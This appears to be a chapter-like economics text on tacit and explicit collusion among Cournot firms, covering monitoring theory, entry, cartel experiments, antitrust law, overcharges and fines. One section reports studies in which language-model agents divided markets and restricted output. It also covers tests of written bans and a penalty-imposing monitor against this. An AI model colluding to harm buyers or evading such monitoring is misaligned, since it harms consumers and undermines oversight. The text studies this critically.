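In Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same price. In many markets each firm has its own private evidence, such as its own lost customers, so they may disagree about whether anyone has cheated. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that Stigler described a third case, in which prices are secret but sales are public.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Bounding Payoffs in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, derived a limit on profit that holds whatever the firms can observe. Their reasoning is that a firm can always ignore its information, wait until some chosen period and then switch to a fixed output. In any equilibrium this must not pay on average. For identical firms, the highest equal profit u that they can sustain must satisfy

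u ≥ (1 − δ)d + δm,

where d is the most a firm could earn by cheating for one period and m is the lowest profit to which its rivals could hold it.

For the five firms m is zero, so producing 9 units each requires a discount factor of at least 4/9, the same minimum as when they see one another's outputs. At a discount factor of 0.3, profit is limited to about 391 each. Firms that see all outputs can already earn 385 each with a single harsh period of punishment, so better monitoring can raise their profit only slightly above that.

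Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, in Cournot competition with linear demand, some information structure would let firms reach the limit. They also describe games in which private, noisy information sustains outcomes that perfect observation cannot, because a player who can't work out what the others are doing can't choose the best moment to cheat. So secrecy does not always hurt collusion, although the limit alone does not show how much profit firms lose with a particular kind of noise.

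### Is collusion too hard to compute?

Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, argues that firms in complex markets lack the computing power to collude, even with plenty of data. The argument uses the idea of an NP-hard problem, which is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If P ≠ NP, as conjectured, no fast method solves all cases of one.

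Maymin proves that three tasks are NP-hard in general when firms sell many products and demand can take many forms: finding the prices that maximise joint profit, checking whether sales data are consistent with every firm having complied, and designing the best punishment. But a firm's most profitable reply to its rivals' current prices is usually easy to compute. Maymin concludes that collusion breaks down because firms cannot detect cheating.

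NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so the conclusion also depends on assuming that detection is hard in the market at hand. Under that assumption, no fast test does noticeably better than guessing. Maymin argues that the assumption holds for almost all demand patterns. It fails in the running example, where a firm that cheats by making 27 units lowers the expected price from 75 to 57. Another firm can check for this drop by comparing two prices.

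The proof that detection is hard also depends on a peculiar market. Maymin turns a logic puzzle into a market in which each firm's sales depend on whether one part of the puzzle is satisfied. Deciding whether any state of demand could explain the sales figures is then equivalent to solving the puzzle. But the firms in this market have all agreed to charge one fixed price and can see one another's prices, so they wouldn't need to solve the puzzle to notice that a firm had undercut the rest.

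The firms in Green and Porter's model punish a low price whatever its cause, so they do not solve the detection problem either. The punishment still deters cheating as long as cheating makes a low price more likely. Maymin accepts that patient firms can sustain approximate collusion with a test that is right more than half the time, and that simple rules such as matching the leader's price may work in simple markets.

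The argument is more convincing about planning. A group of firms selling thousands of related products may be unable to find the exact outputs that maximize their joint profit. But they can gain without finding them, because a small joint cut in output from the Cournot equilibrium raises every firm's profit.

### Unequal costs and the division of the market

In the earlier example of two firms with unit costs of 30 and 45, maximizing joint profit requires the second firm to close in return for payments from the first. Such payments can expose an illegal cartel. The second firm also has to trust the first to keep paying after the plant has shut.

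If the two firms can't pay each other, they can fix their market shares instead. Suppose they keep their Cournot shares, 7/11 and 4/11, and cut total output from 55 units to 45. Their profits rise from 1,225 and 400 to about 1,289 and 491. Together they earn 1,780, which is 245 less than the joint maximum because the second firm is still producing at high cost. If each firm would respond to cheating by returning permanently to its Cournot output, both comply at any discount factor above about 0.51. In this example, unequal costs therefore reduce the gain from collusion but don't make collusion unstable.

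The firms still have to agree on the shares. An equal split of the 45 units would give the first firm a profit of only 1,012.5, so it would refuse. At a price of 75, it needs at least 60.5% of the market to do as well as in the Cournot equilibrium, and the second firm needs at least 29.6%. They can bargain over the remaining tenth. They also disagree about the price, since with fixed shares the first firm does best at 75 and the second at 82.5.

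Each firm has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement. Some firms have given competitors factory tours to convince them that the host's costs are low, and some have argued that past sales should determine future shares. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of empirical research on cartels, found that price wars often result from such bargaining when market conditions change. A price war may therefore be part of bargaining rather than a response to cheating or a planned reaction to a low price.

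Constant market shares are common in real cartels. Levenstein and Suslow cite work by Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell that offers unequal costs as a possible explanation. If costs change from period to period, efficiency requires the firms with high costs in each period to stop producing. This is easier to arrange where firms compete for separate jobs, as in bid rigging. Green and Porter mention a scheme in the high-voltage switchgear industry that used the phases of the moon to decide which firm would submit the lowest bid. Cartels can also divide a market by territory, so that poaching is easy to spot.

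A large low-cost producer can help hold a cartel together. In a recession, it can cut its own output so that less efficient members survive. Some economists think Saudi Arabia has played this role in OPEC, the oil exporters' group. But a very large firm may be hard to discipline if its rivals are too small to punish it.

### Entry

Collusion raises profits, and high profits attract new producers. Suppose each firm in the running example pays a fixed cost of 200 per period. Five firms can cover this in the Cournot equilibrium, where each earns 225, but six firms could not. If the five collude and admit any newcomer as an equal partner, firms will keep entering until there are ten, each earning 202.5. The original five would then each have 2.5 left after the fixed cost, compared with 25 without collusion. In this market collusion pays only if entry is slow enough for the early gains to outweigh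 the later drop in profit.

Incumbents might try to keep newcomers out. Vasconcelos's *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* reviews models in which incumbents threaten to produce so much that entry would be unprofitable, or let an entrant's share grow slowly until the entrant is a full partner. Vasconcelos doubts that the harshest threat would work, because an entrant that earned nothing could report the cartel to the authorities.

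Growing demand helps collusion by making future profits larger compared with the gain from cheating today, but it also makes entry more attractive. Vasconcelos models a market with two incumbents and one potential entrant that must pay a one-time cost to enter. Demand grows by a factor μ each period, and the firms return permanently to Cournot output if anyone cheats. After entry, the three firms can sustain the joint maximum if μδ is at least 4/7, which is the usual threshold for three firms with the discount factor δ adjusted for growth.

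Collusion may nevertheless be impossible before entry. With the running example's demand and cost, and ignoring growth, each of two Cournot firms earns 900, while each of three colluding firms earns 675. In the period just before the entrant arrives, an incumbent that complies can expect only 675 from then on. If it cheats, it gains immediately, and the entrant delays its arrival because it now expects Cournot competition, which would give it 506. Until it enters, the incumbents earn 900 each, so the early part of the punishment is better for them than continued collusion.

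If the firms aren't patient enough, an incumbent will cheat in that period. Both incumbents can foresee this, so collusion fails in every earlier period too. When μδ is high enough, the later losses from cheating outweigh the gains, and the firms can sustain the joint maximum both before and after entry.

Vasconcelos links this result to a European merger case. In 1999 the European Commission blocked the merger of two British package-holiday companies, Airtours and First Choice, partly because it believed slow growth and high barriers to entry would help the remaining large firms coordinate. The Court of First Instance overturned the decision in 2002, finding that demand was growing strongly and that new firms faced no significant barriers to entry. The court's reasoning fits the model only where entry is possible and growth isn't extremely fast.

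Cartels may also try to eliminate outsiders, whether those firms refused to join or were never invited. Marshall, Marx and Samkharadze (2025) model this behavior. Removing an outsider reduces competition and makes it harder for members to cheat secretly, so the incentive to do it is stronger for cartels whose members still compete with each other. Marshall, Marx and Samkharadze found support for their predictions in a sample of cartels prosecuted by the European Commission.

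### How long real cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels last about five years on average, but many collapse within a year, many others last between five and ten years, and some last for decades. These figures come mainly from cartels that were legal or that prosecutors caught, and nobody knows whether undetected cartels last longer.

Cheating ends some cartels, but entry and bargaining problems end more. This is consistent with Stigler's emphasis on policing, because successful cartels put a lot of effort into it. They sell through a joint agency, or their members report regularly to one another or to a third party. They prefer such monitoring to price wars, which hurt every member. In some cartels, senior executives set the policy and lower-level managers handle monitoring and everyday disputes.

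The two main causes of cartel failure are bargaining problems and entry. Bargaining sometimes gets easier as members gain experience, and in some industries firms have formed one cartel after another, with later ones lasting longer. The risk of entry grows over time because outsiders have longer to respond to high prices. Many cartels have succeeded in industries with many firms, but these cartels almost always relied on a trade association.

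A cartel that lasted a long time did not necessarily have much effect. Some formally existed for years without keeping prices up for long. Most of the studies Levenstein and Suslow reviewed found that prices rose when a cartel formed, but very few found that prices reached the level that would maximise joint profit.

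## Experiments with people and with learning algorithms

Repeated play allows both the Cournot output and the output that maximizes joint profit, so theory alone doesn't show whether firms in Cournot markets actually leave the equilibrium together. Experimenters therefore have people act as the firms and pay them according to their profits. Because the experimenters set demand and costs, they can compare the outputs people choose with both benchmarks.

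Many of these experiments use a market in which the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to produce. Every output is a tenth larger than in the running example. Joint profit is greatest at a total output of 49.5, and the price falls to unit cost at 99. Total output at the Cournot equilibrium is 66 with two firms, about 74 with three, 79 with four, 83 with five and 85 with six.

### The number of firms

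Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. They found some collusion with two firms and outputs close to the Cournot level with three. Firms in markets of four or five never colluded, and total output usually settled at or above the Cournot level.

Later experiments mostly agree, though they differ about three firms. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier work with two new experiments with 368 participants. They found that tacit collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four, whether or not the firms are identical. Earlier studies had not clearly shown the drop from three to four. Even with two firms the effect is modest. Melkonyan and colleagues note that people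 depart from the Nash equilibrium much less when they choose quantities than when they choose prices, if they depart from it at all.

The number of firms might matter because two people coordinate more easily than four. It might also matter because a firm with fewer rivals gains less by cheating, relative to what it loses if collusion ends. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022) separated these explanations in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. Their participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups, with a payoff table or calculator showing what each choice would earn. In the ordinary version, the price was 81 minus total output and each unit cost 1. Groups of two restricted output more than groups of four, as in earlier work.

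In the other version, each firm's price was 81 minus its own output and minus three times the average output of its rivals. Whether the market had two, three or four firms, the joint maximum was 10 units per firm, the Cournot output was 16 units per firm, and the incentive to cheat was the same. With these held constant, the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit.

This counts against the idea that small groups are simply better at coordinating. It does not prove that the temptation to cheat explains the usual pattern, because the second version also narrowed the range of outputs and relabelled them so that no benchmark fell on a round number. The temptation grows with the number of firms in a standard Cournot market, so the number of firms is still a useful guide to where collusion is likely.

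Because the game always ends after 20 rounds, standard theory predicts no collusion in either version. Hanaki and Masiliūnas use a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. This model predicts lower output in smaller groups in the ordinary version but not in the other. Some of the low output that experimenters record as collusion may therefore come from mistakes.

### Copying the most profitable firm

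Output above the Cournot level is harder to explain, since any firm producing that much could earn more by cutting back alone. One explanation is that people copy whichever firm earned the most. All firms sell at the same price, so if that price exceeds unit cost, the firm with the largest output makes the largest profit.

Suppose the five firms in the running example each make 15 units and one of them tries 16. The price falls from 45 to 44. The profit of the firm that expanded falls from 225 to 224, while the other four firms' profits fall to 210. If they copy it, all five make 16 units and earn 160. Further trials raise output in the same way until each firm makes 18 units, where the price equals unit cost and profits are zero. A firm that then tries 19 loses more than the others, so they have no reason to copy it. Fernando Vega-Redondo derived this prediction in 1997, and several experiments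 have confirmed it.

These experiments were short, but in 2015 Daniel Friedman and three colleagues let participants play for 1,200 rounds. Markets of two and three firms that began with very high outputs slowly became collusive. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with two and four firms, using the standard market in which the price is 100 minus total output. They ran six markets of each size, and each round lasted four seconds. Participants knew that a larger total output lowered the price, but they did not know the formula for profit. After every round they saw each firm's output and profit, which made it easy to copy the most profitable firm.

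| Average total output | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Joint maximum | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Cournot equilibrium | 66 | 79.2 |
| Rounds 1–50 | 74.5 | 116.2 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 69.5 | 102.2 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 59.0 | 91.0 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 58.6 | 89.0 |

Markets differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Three of the six pairs kept to the joint maximum, while the other three settled near the Cournot output. Of the six groups of four, three stayed close to the point where price equals unit cost, and the other three reached the Cournot output at least part of the time. Only one group of four came near the joint maximum, around round 800, and it later returned to the Cournot level.

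In the last 400 rounds, each firm in the groups of four made about 22 units and earned 222 on average, compared with 392 in the Cournot equilibrium. Given its rivals' output, a firm could have raised its profit to about 260 by cutting only its own output to 16 units. The participants had not yet found their best responses, so their behaviour provides little evidence about whether a joint cut would have lasted, which is the problem that theories of collusion address.

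The pairs are more informative. Their screens showed how many rounds remained, so by the argument from a known last period they should have produced the Cournot output in every round, yet half of the pairs colluded. There were only six pairs, so that share is a rough estimate.

The design of an experiment can also raise average output. Hanaki and Masiliūnas point out that participants in their ordinary four-firm market could choose anything from 0 to 50 units, although the Cournot output was 16. A person choosing carelessly was therefore much more likely to choose more than 16 units than fewer.

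### Talk without contracts

Non-binding communication could still help firms in repeated play choose among the many possible equilibria. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, tested its effect in markets of two, four and six firms, again with a price of 100 minus total output. In half the markets, participants could exchange typed messages for one minute before the first round and 30 seconds before each later one. Everyone saw all the outputs and the price after each round. The 180 participants earned about 15 euros on average.

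Every market ran for at least 20 rounds. After that, there was a five-in-six chance of another round each time. This chance works like a discount factor of 0.83, which is high enough to sustain the joint maximum in markets of all three sizes, with or without messages.

Without messages, pairs produced significantly less than the Cournot output, and behaviour became more competitive as the number of firms rose to four and then six. With messages, the number of firms made no significant difference. Messages therefore raised profits more in larger markets, although the gain grew less from four firms to six than from two to four. If firms produced the Cournot output without messages and maximised joint profit with them, messages would add 272 to the combined profit of two firms, 882 for four and 1,250 for six.

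In theory, six firms could sustain the joint maximum, but they did so only with help. This suggests that patience is not the main obstacle in larger markets. The obstacle is more likely the difficulty of settling on the same plan. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that explicit cartels need not be most common in markets with the fewest firms, because those firms gain least from talking.

Other experiments that allowed communication gave similar results. According to Fonseca and colleagues' review, James Friedman found in 1967 that pairs who could communicate often reached the joint maximum. In a 2015 experiment, Normann and others found almost perfect monopoly in three-firm markets, and Gomez-Martinez and colleagues came close to it with four firms selling differentiated products. Waichman, Requate and Siang had students and managers play in markets of two and three firms and found less collusion.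 The managers chose lower outputs than the students when participants could send only ready-made messages, but the two groups behaved alike when they could communicate freely.

None of these firms could sign a contract, so the experiments don't test the theories of binding agreements. Participants also faced no fines for colluding and no new competitors. Real cartels face both, so talk probably has a larger effect in the laboratory than in most markets.

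### Low output without punishment

Economists have also simulated Cournot markets in which computer programs learn how much to produce. Many used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each possible output. It usually picks the output with the highest score, sometimes tries another, and adjusts the scores according to the resulting profits. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Kimbrough and others (2005) found that simple adaptive rules led firms close to the monopoly output, and Waltman and Kaymak (2008) and Xu (2021) found profits above the competitive level with reinforcement learners such as Q-learning. For other learning methods, researchers have proved that output converges to the Cournot equilibrium under suitable conditions.

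A low output does not by itself show that the programs are colluding. Collusion requires that if one firm produces more, the others respond in a way that makes the increase unprofitable. Programs can arrive at a low output without any such response because they have not experimented enough. Suppose two firms in the running example each try 22.5 and 30 units, and happen to switch between them at the same times. Each records a profit of 1,012.5 from the lower output and 900 from the higher one, so both settle on 22.5. Either could earn 1,125 by moving to 30 alone, but neither has tried it. Better experimentation would end this arrangement, but it would not end collusion, because a colluding firm that tried a higher output would find it unprofitable once the others responded.

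Researchers can tell the two apart by forcing one program to raise its output for a round and watching how the others respond. The same doubt applies to experiments with people, because average outputs alone do not show what a participant would have done if a rival had cheated.

### Language models that divide markets

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) replaced these simple learners with large language models, AI systems that generate text and can follow written instructions. Two copies of the same model acted as firms selling two products. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. In the main version, one firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

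The firms played for 50 rounds without knowing when play would stop. They could not communicate, but each saw its own results and market shares for the past 15 rounds and could leave written plans for itself. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion.

In these markets, firms can collude by each leaving one product to the other. The table compares such outcomes with the Cournot equilibrium. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that, in Lin and colleagues' results, older models often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The last row assumes that both firms do this, each favouring its cheaper product.

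| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit of each firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (Cournot equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
| 60 and 0 (joint maximum) | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 3,613 |

In a run that Lin and colleagues describe as representative, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 divided the products completely, and consumer surplus was 73% of its Cournot level. At the joint maximum it would have been 67%, so these firms came close to full collusion. The division also appeared when the two unit costs were 49 and 50. Market division alone is poor evidence of collusion, however, because many of the six models tested divided the products but only a few also restricted output enough to harm buyers. In the 80-and-5 case, the firms specialise heavily yet earn slightly less than in the Cournot equilibrium, while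 buyers do better.

Lin and colleagues observed that firms never went back to making a product they had dropped, even though it would have raised their short-run profit. At the joint maximum, a firm that made 20 units of its more expensive product would earn an extra 200 in that round. If its rival responded by returning to Cournot output for good, the firm would lose 356 in every later round, so even a fairly impatient firm would stay out. Lin and colleagues infer that the models understood this threat.

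The evidence for that is weak. If a firm never returns to a market, no response to its return can be observed, and the experiment did not force any firm to return. The instructions also advised that making none of a product might be justified, especially when its cost was high, so a model could have stayed out simply because it followed this advice. The firms' written notes are mixed evidence. One by GPT-4.1 warned of "sudden retaliation", but in another, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered going back into a market it had left, which Lin and colleagues call competitive behaviour.

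The experiment also has only two firms, so it cannot show whether some of the firms in a market could collude without the others. In a price-setting experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models raised prices by 22% with two sellers and 36% with three, but by only 3% with five.

### Testing rules against market division

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same two-product market to test ways of preventing collusion. They paired three newer models with themselves and with one another, and ran 90 markets under each of three regimes. The first regime had no rule. In the second, each firm's instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program monitored outputs and market shares and imposed penalties. These started with a warning, followed by fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and a firm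 could also be suspended from the market for several rounds.

Each market received a grade based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their Cournot levels. Half of the markets without a rule fell into the most severe grade, as did 44% of those with the written ban and 6% of those with penalties. The ban did not reliably improve grades, and pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had a worse average grade with it than without it. This fits the theory of self-enforcing agreements, in which a promise affects behaviour only if breaking it would leave the promiser worse off.

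It is less clear whether the penalties reduced collusion, because the grades are not based on prices or profits. If each firm makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, the market gets the most severe grade, even though neither firm earns more than in the Cournot equilibrium. Without a rule, the two firms' combined profit averaged 79,829 per run, less than they would earn in 28 rounds of Cournot play. The firms' instructions included a rolling history of 30 rounds, so the runs were probably longer than that. If so, these firms earned less on average than Cournot competitors would have.

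The penalties also depended on the same two measures as the grades, so the experiment shows that language models respond to fines for specialising. Showing that fines prevent collusion would require comparing outputs and prices with the Cournot and joint-maximum levels.

### When longer memory leads to collusion

The simulations leave open why learning would lead to collusion when the Cournot output is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, answer this for one kind of learning. Firms in their model see one another's outputs with a little noise and remember a fixed number of past rounds. They learn over long blocks of rounds:

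1. Each firm holds a belief about how its rivals respond to recent outputs, and plays almost its best response to that belief throughout the block.
2. At the end of the block, the firm may test the belief against what it saw. If the belief fails, the firm picks a new one at random.
3. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it but occasionally picks a new one anyway. It does this less often the more profit it expects.

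Wang and Wu prove that as this experimentation and errors in the tests become very rare, the firms spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest profit of any firm. The firm that expects the least profit experiments most often, so it is the most likely to upset an arrangement. Arrangements therefore last longest when even the worst-off firm does well. If identical Cournot firms are patient enough, remember enough and see outputs accurately enough, this process can bring their profits arbitrarily close to the highest they could earn by all producing the same output.

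Firms need memory to punish. Wang and Wu's proof uses a punishment in which the firms return to Cournot output for a fixed number of rounds after any output that departs from the plan. In the running example, two rounds of punishment are enough to protect the joint maximum if the discount factor is at least about 0.93. Firms that remember only one round cannot carry out this particular punishment. A longer memory never lowers the lowest profit the firms expect, because they can always ignore the extra rounds.

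Unlike a low output in a simulation, these outcomes are equilibria in which no firm can gain much by deviating, so they count as true collusion. The result depends on the third step, because if firms experimented at a rate unrelated to profit, the proof would give no reason to expect collusion over the Cournot output. The model also requires firms to know demand and their own costs, and to start and end their blocks together. The calculation also quickly becomes large. If each of five firms can choose any whole number of units from 0 to 30, there are over 28 million combinations of outputs in one round and over 800 trillion in two.

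When costs are unequal, the outcome may not benefit all the firms. In the earlier example of two firms with unit costs of 30 and 45, the Cournot profits are 1,225 and 400. The highest profit that both firms could earn is about 830 each, which they would get by taking turns as the only seller. If the firms are patient enough to sustain this, Wang and Wu's rule selects an outcome close to it. They would count it as collusion because the lowest profit has risen above 400, but the low-cost firm would earn much less than its Cournot profit of 1,225.

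## The antitrust objections

Most countries prohibit the kind of agreement the five firms would like to make. The first economic objection is that collusion transfers money from buyers to the firms and destroys surplus, because buyers give up units that were worth more to them than the units cost to make. An agreement that only restricts output has no benefit to offset these losses. In the running example, moving from the Cournot equilibrium to the joint maximum costs buyers 1,800 and earns the firms an extra 900, so total surplus falls by 900.

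Collusion between firms with unequal costs can raise total surplus even though buyers lose, so the claim that collusion lowers total surplus has exceptions. Someone who objects to cartels only because they waste resources would have to accept a few of them, but someone who also objects to the transfer from buyers to firms would not.

Lawyers worried about restricted output long before economists measured its effects. *Antitrust’s Goals for Production*, published in Herbert Hovenkamp's newsletter The Monopoly Problem (2026), quotes the US Supreme Court's 1911 Standard Oil decision. In it, Chief Justice White listed the evils of monopoly: the power to fix prices, the power to limit production and the danger of worse quality.

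### How much cartels overcharge

An overcharge is the amount by which a cartel's price exceeds the price buyers would otherwise have paid, usually expressed as a percentage of that lower price. In the running example, full collusion raises the price from 45 to 75, an overcharge of 67%. Most real cartels achieve less. Connor and Lande, in *How High Do Cartels Raise Prices?*, collected every published economic study of individual cartels and, separately, every final US verdict in which a neutral fact-finder reported an overcharge. The median overcharge was 25% in the studies and 22% in the verdicts. Connor (2014) later surveyed 2,041 estimates and found a median of 23%.

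Connor and Lande's averages are higher, at 49% and 31%, because a few cartels raised prices enormously. Haucap, Karacuka and Inke (2025), in *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines*, report an average overcharge of 591% and a median of 144% for cartels in generic consumer goods. The median is a better guide to a typical cartel's overcharge.

Some economists think even the medians are too high. The estimates come from court rulings, government reports, historical case studies and working papers, which use different methods. Antitrust authorities' estimates tend to be higher than those in historical case studies. Haucap and colleagues cite Boyer and Kotchoni, who corrected for such biases in 2015 and got a median of 16%. *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges* (Padilla, Andreu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a study for the European Commission removed the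 less credible estimates and found 18%.

Some of the disagreement arises only because studies measure the overcharge as a share of different prices. Haucap and colleagues report that Smuda's 2014 study of European cartels found a median overcharge of 18.4% of the cartel's own price. That equals 22.5% of the price without the cartel.

The typical overcharge is therefore between about 16% and 25%. Even at 16%, the price in the running example would be 52.2, and buyers would lose 514 while firms gained 380, a net loss of 134. That loss is large for such a modest price rise because the Cournot price is already 15 above unit cost.

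In the cleaned data, 23% of cartels overcharged by less than 10%, and 7% had no measurable effect on prices. Padilla and colleagues, consultants who appear as expert witnesses in damages cases, argue from these figures that courts should not dismiss a small overcharge estimate as implausible.

All the surveys leave out undiscovered cartels. Haucap and colleagues mention findings that convicted cartels raised prices about as much as legal or unpunished ones. This suggests that prosecutors do not catch only the most harmful cartels, but it provides little evidence about those that stay secret.

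### Agreements to restrict output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. They treat others as illegal per se, which means defendants cannot argue that the agreement was harmless or useful.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940), which concerned quantities as well as prices. Major oil companies had bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to stop it from depressing the market price. The Court held that a combination formed to raise, lower or stabilise a price, and having that effect, is illegal per se. Prosecutors did not have to show that the resulting prices were unreasonably high or that the companies could control the market.

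Small coalitions in a Cournot market usually lose money, but they still hurt buyers, which is a reason to ban bare agreements regardless of market power. If two of the five firms combine and the others adjust, the price rises from 45 to 48 and buyers lose 220.5. The ban costs such a coalition nothing. A small group that still wants to cooperate probably has another purpose, such as sharing a plant or developing a product, and courts generally apply the rule of reason to restrictions that a genuine joint project needs. Joint pricing by Cournot's copper and zinc sellers benefited buyers, but those sellers made complements and did not compete with each other.

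Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (formerly Article 81) prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and lists agreements to limit or control production among its examples. If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, the authorities do not have to prove that prices rose.

Unlike the per se rule, Article 101 allows a defence. An agreement is lawful if it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical progress, and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must also restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in the market. A bare output restriction is unlikely to meet these conditions, because consumers get no share of the gain.

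### Restraint without an agreement

Tacit collusion, which American lawyers call conscious parallelism, generally breaks neither rule. To prove an agreement indirectly, a US plaintiff must show further facts that independent behaviour would not easily explain, such as an exchange of confidential plans or a step that would have made no sense for a firm unless its rivals had agreed to take it too.

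The law professor Donald Turner defended this position in 1962. He argued that an oligopolist who considers rivals' reactions is only doing what any sensible firm does, and that a court could not usefully order it to stop. In the running example, a judge would have to tell each firm to ignore what its rivals will do next month, or tell it how much to make. To arrive at 15 units, the judge would need to know demand and costs, and would in effect be regulating the industry. Turner preferred to break up the largest firms in such markets.

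Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms do not have to restrict output just because they are few. Each one chooses to do so, expecting the others to do the same, which resembles accepting an offer by acting on it. A fine would make this choice less attractive without requiring a court to set any firm's output.

Louis Kaplow took the criticism further in his 2013 book *Competition Policy and Price Fixing*, arguing that the harm to buyers depends on the price, not on how the firms reached their understanding. In his view, enforcers who look for secret meetings will find them mainly in markets where firms need to meet to collude, and will miss the concentrated markets where collusion is easiest. Experiments give this argument some support, since pairs of participants often restrict output without communicating, while larger groups need to exchange messages. But they also suggest that a ban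 on talking prevents much of the collusion that larger groups could achieve.

Collusion would be difficult to prove under Posner and Kaplow's approach. Suppose a court sees five firms selling a total of 60 units at a price of 60. If each unit costs 30 to make, the firms are colluding, because they would sell 75 units in the Cournot equilibrium. If each unit costs 48, the same price and output are the Cournot equilibrium. The court would have to estimate costs quite accurately, largely from the firms' own records, and a mistake could lead it to punish firms that were competing. This seems the best reason to keep the agreement requirement where the lawful price is itself above cost. Posner, by then a federal judge, applied the requirement in 2015 when he ruled for mobile-phone carriers on the ground that tacit collusion is not illegal.

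### Pricing software and egg prices

Competitors who use the same pricing software may be able to coordinate without speaking to one another. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, a private lawsuit, the plaintiffs allege that competing Atlantic City hotels used a common pricing platform. A district court dismissed the complaint, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal in July 2026.

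The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) summarises the allegations that the appeals court found sufficient. The hotels allegedly gave the platform current, non-public data on prices and occupancy, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. The plaintiffs still have to prove this. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, pointed out in September that prosecutors in a criminal case would have to prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt. He advised companies to "know what data go in, where the outputs go".

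The Division has a similar case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In the third quarter of 2026, the Division reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a federal court allowed a group of states to pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords.

These cases involve competitors that allegedly pooled private information. The legal position is different if each firm runs its own program and the programs learn from market data to restrict output. In experiments, language models have divided markets without communicating. That would probably not be an agreement in the legal sense, although buyers could pay just as much.

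Many prosecutions still concern agreements made directly between people. In August 2026 a jury in Oklahoma City convicted Sioux Erosion Control and two individuals of fixing prices and rigging bids. The charges covered more than $100 million of publicly funded transport construction contracts. According to Morrison Foerster, trial evidence showed that the defendants and their competitors divided contracts by region and either bid deliberately high or declined to bid.

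Prices alone are much weaker evidence, as the dispute over American eggs shows. The average price of a dozen eggs in US supermarkets rose from $1.93 in January 2022 to $4.82 a year later. The usual explanation was bird flu, which contributed to the deaths of 43 million laying hens in 2022. *Maybe There Was an Egg Cartel After All* (2026), an article excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that economists dismissed talk of collusion for years, but federal investigators have now found evidence that could support it.

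High prices and high profits would not prove collusion, because a shortage can cause both. If disease shut down two of the five Cournot firms, the price would rise from 45 to 52.5, and each surviving firm's profit would rise from 225 to 506 without any agreement. Investigators therefore need evidence of what the producers told one another, or evidence that producers held back eggs when selling them would have raised their own individual profits.

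### Fines, damages and leniency

A firm deciding whether to join a cartel has to compare the extra profit with the penalties it might face. According to Haucap and colleagues, the European Commission calculates a cartel fine by taking a share of the firm's annual sales of the product, typically 15–20%, and multiplying it by the number of years the firm took part. It then adds an "entry fee" of 15–25% of one year's sales. The total cannot exceed 10% of the firm's annual turnover from all products.

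If the five firms collude fully for five one-year periods, each sells 9 units a year at a price of 75, for annual revenue of 675. With both parts of the fine set at a rate of 18%, each firm would owe 729, less than its 900 of extra profit from colluding. A firm that sells nothing else would owe far less, because the cap limits its fine to 67.5, which it earns back in less than five months of collusion.

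In the United States, the calculation of a fine starts from 20% of affected sales over the whole period, on the assumption that price-fixing brings an average gain of 10%. Connor and Lande consider that figure much too low. US buyers can also sue for three times their losses. Each firm in the example overcharges its buyers by 270 a year, so treble damages would be 810 for each year of collusion, against an extra profit of 180. If these damages were the only penalty the firm expected, colluding would be worthwhile only if the chance of paying them were below 22%.

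Penalties have often been too low to remove the gain from collusion. In a 2008 study by Bolotova and Connor, cited by Haucap and colleagues, fines and damages together averaged 18.9% of affected sales, while the overcharge averaged 27.8%. The median penalty was only 4.9%. Penalties also rose with the volume of sales but not with the overcharge, so a cartel risked little extra by raising its price further.

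Haucap and colleagues estimate that overcharges in the EU fell after the Commission adopted its current fining guidelines in 2006. But the Commission also heavily revised its leniency programme that year, so it is hard to tell how much the fines contributed.

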